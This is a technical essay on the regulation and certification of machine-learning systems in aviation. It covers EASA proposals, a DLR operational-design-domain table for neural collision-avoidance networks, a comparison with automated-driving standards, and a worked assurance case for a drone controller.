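EASA's detailed rules for machine learning were still proposals in September 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) lists two of them:

- Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.
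- Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that act with little or no human intervention. EASA allowed ten weeks for comments.

The specifications are a general framework. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to individual branches of aviation. The September paper's list of recent work does not include such a proposal.

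The same paper suggests questions that authorities can ask applicants, including how they selected their datasets, whether the data are representative, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment. The questions have no numerical pass marks. EASA wants the amount of evidence to be proportionate to the risk, so an authority would presumably ask for more evidence for a network that steers a drone than for one that helps a mechanic find dents.

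EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are also writing a joint standard for developing and certifying machine-learning components, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. A draft was open for comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's working group page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, though another version of the page gives 30 June. A developer in late 2026 can therefore prepare evidence along these lines but has no final standard to certify against.

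### An ODD written down variable by variable

Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tried out EASA's objectives on HCAS and VCAS, the open-source neural collision avoidance systems for turns and for climbs and descents. They started with a description of how pilots would use the combined system, listed its operating conditions, and worked out which of these matter to each network. Their table for HCAS has 18 entries. (The paper's discussion gives 16, which is the number for VCAS.) These are some of them:

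| Variable | Permitted values | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace class | C | Constant |
| Flight rules | Instrument or visual | Blank |
| Type of aircraft, both | Aeroplane | Constant |
| Airspeed, each aircraft | 0 to 600 knots | Blank |
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 122,000 ft | Blank |
| Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 s | Blank |
| Ownship's turn-rate capability | At least 3 degrees per second | Blank |
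| Pilot's reaction time | 0 s | Constant |
| GPS error, both aircraft | None | Constant |

Writing the conditions down makes assumptions visible. An operational design domain (ODD) for ACAS Xu from the MLEAP project has only six variables, all describing the speeds and relative positions of the aircraft. It does not specify the type of aircraft, so a dataset could include helicopters and still meet its limits. The DLR table excludes helicopters. It also shows that the system assumes pilots react instantly and GPS has no errors, so a reviewer can challenge those assumptions.

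Engineers can often calculate the ranges. Two aircraft flying directly towards each other at 600 knots each cover about 122,000 feet in 60 seconds, which matches the limit in the table. Frequencies have to come from traffic data, and the table doesn't include any frequencies. Seven of its 18 variables have a single fixed value, and the distribution column is blank for the other eleven. A test set in which every aircraft flies at 600 knots would meet the table's speed limit as well as one based on radar recordings. The table also omits the shares of instrument and visual flights, which determine how many encounters should come from a correlated model and how many from an uncorrelated one.

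Werner and colleagues explain that the distributions depend on data the developer has yet to collect. But if developers fill them in from their own dataset, the dataset will match the ODD automatically, however much it differs from real traffic. The researchers find it unclear whether EASA allows developers to derive an ODD from collected data. They criticise the MLEAP version for leaving out distributions, which EASA requires, and say their own set of variables only partly meets EASA's objective because it also lacks them.

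The discussion suggests that specifying a distribution for turn-rate capability would keep the data from containing too many straight flight paths. But the table specifies no such distribution, and the variable describes how sharply the ownship can turn, not how often either aircraft turns.

The researchers acknowledge that the format also cannot make one variable's range depend on another's. Even if visual flights are always slower than 600 knots, the table permits a visual flight at that speed. An ODD can also include conditions for which the networks were not built. The HCAS networks that Christensen and colleagues tested were built for encounters in which both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), a tiny part of the range in this table.

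### How road-vehicle rules compare

Standards for automated driving also begin with an operational design domain (ODD). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in ISO 34501, which covers limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Developers then choose scenarios within those limits, following standards such as ISO 34502. ISO 21448 also covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot handle real conditions.

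Skoglund and colleagues turn an ODD into a file that software can check, so that it can reject a lane width outside the permitted range, for example. The format could also store the probability of an event, but they did not explore this in their basic version. As with the DLR table, someone still has to measure the frequencies that would go in it.

Developers often leave out increasingly improbable situations once the chance that these contain an unreasonable risk is low enough. To justify this, a developer must know how often the omitted situations occur and how badly the car would handle them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the data's distribution should match the real environment, which coverage alone does not show.

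Skoglund and colleagues also expect a well-defined ODD to reduce the amount of physical testing. It does leave fewer situations to cover, but the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given failure rate stays the same, because the 3/n rule depends only on the rate. To support the same rate within its own ODD, a car that drives only on dry motorways needs as many trials as one that drives everywhere.

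As adopted in 2022, the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios and suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify safety in other ways. By the 3/n rule, showing this rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The limit does not specify how closely the test scenarios must match real traffic.

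### An assurance case for a learned controller

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a drone with a neural controller will have at most 50 NMACs per million encounters in service. Fresh, unweighted simulations of a million encounters produced 10 NMACs, so the 95% upper limit for the encounter model is about 17 per million. The case could look like this:

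| Step | Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone flies only within its ODD | ODD table, flight restrictions, onboard monitoring | Reviewed by experts, partly tested |
| 2 | The tested controller is the one in service | Software records | Checked |
| 3 | The NMAC rate under the encounter model is at most 17 per million | A million new encounters | Measured, with 95% confidence |
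| 4 | No encounter in which the controller can fail is more than 2.9 times as common in service as in the model | Radar comparisons, expert agreement on drone traffic | Largely assumed |
| 5 | The simulator is at least as pessimistic as real flight | Flight tests, recorded sensor errors and pilot responses | Measured for typical encounters, assumed for rare ones |
| 6 | Traffic stays the same, or the developer repeats the tests | Monitoring in service | A commitment |

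In step 4, the developer assumes that the encounters are representative. The largest mismatch that the case can tolerate is a factor of 2.9, which is the claimed limit of 50 divided by 17. Stating this number gives reviewers something specific to dispute and lets them see how the steps depend on each other. If sensor errors made NMACs 50% more common in flight than in the simulator, the factor would fall to just under 2.

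The developer can support step 4 by sorting the failures by type. Suppose eight of the ten NMACs involve an intruder that turns at the last moment, and new radar recordings show that such encounters are five times as common as in the model. The estimated rate then rises from 10 to 42 per million, which is still below 50. But because the sample contains only eight failures of this type, the upper limit rises above 70 and the case fails. More simulations could lower that limit, but would leave little margin below 50. The developer would probably have to improve how the controller handles late turns, then test the new version on fresh encounters from a corrected model.
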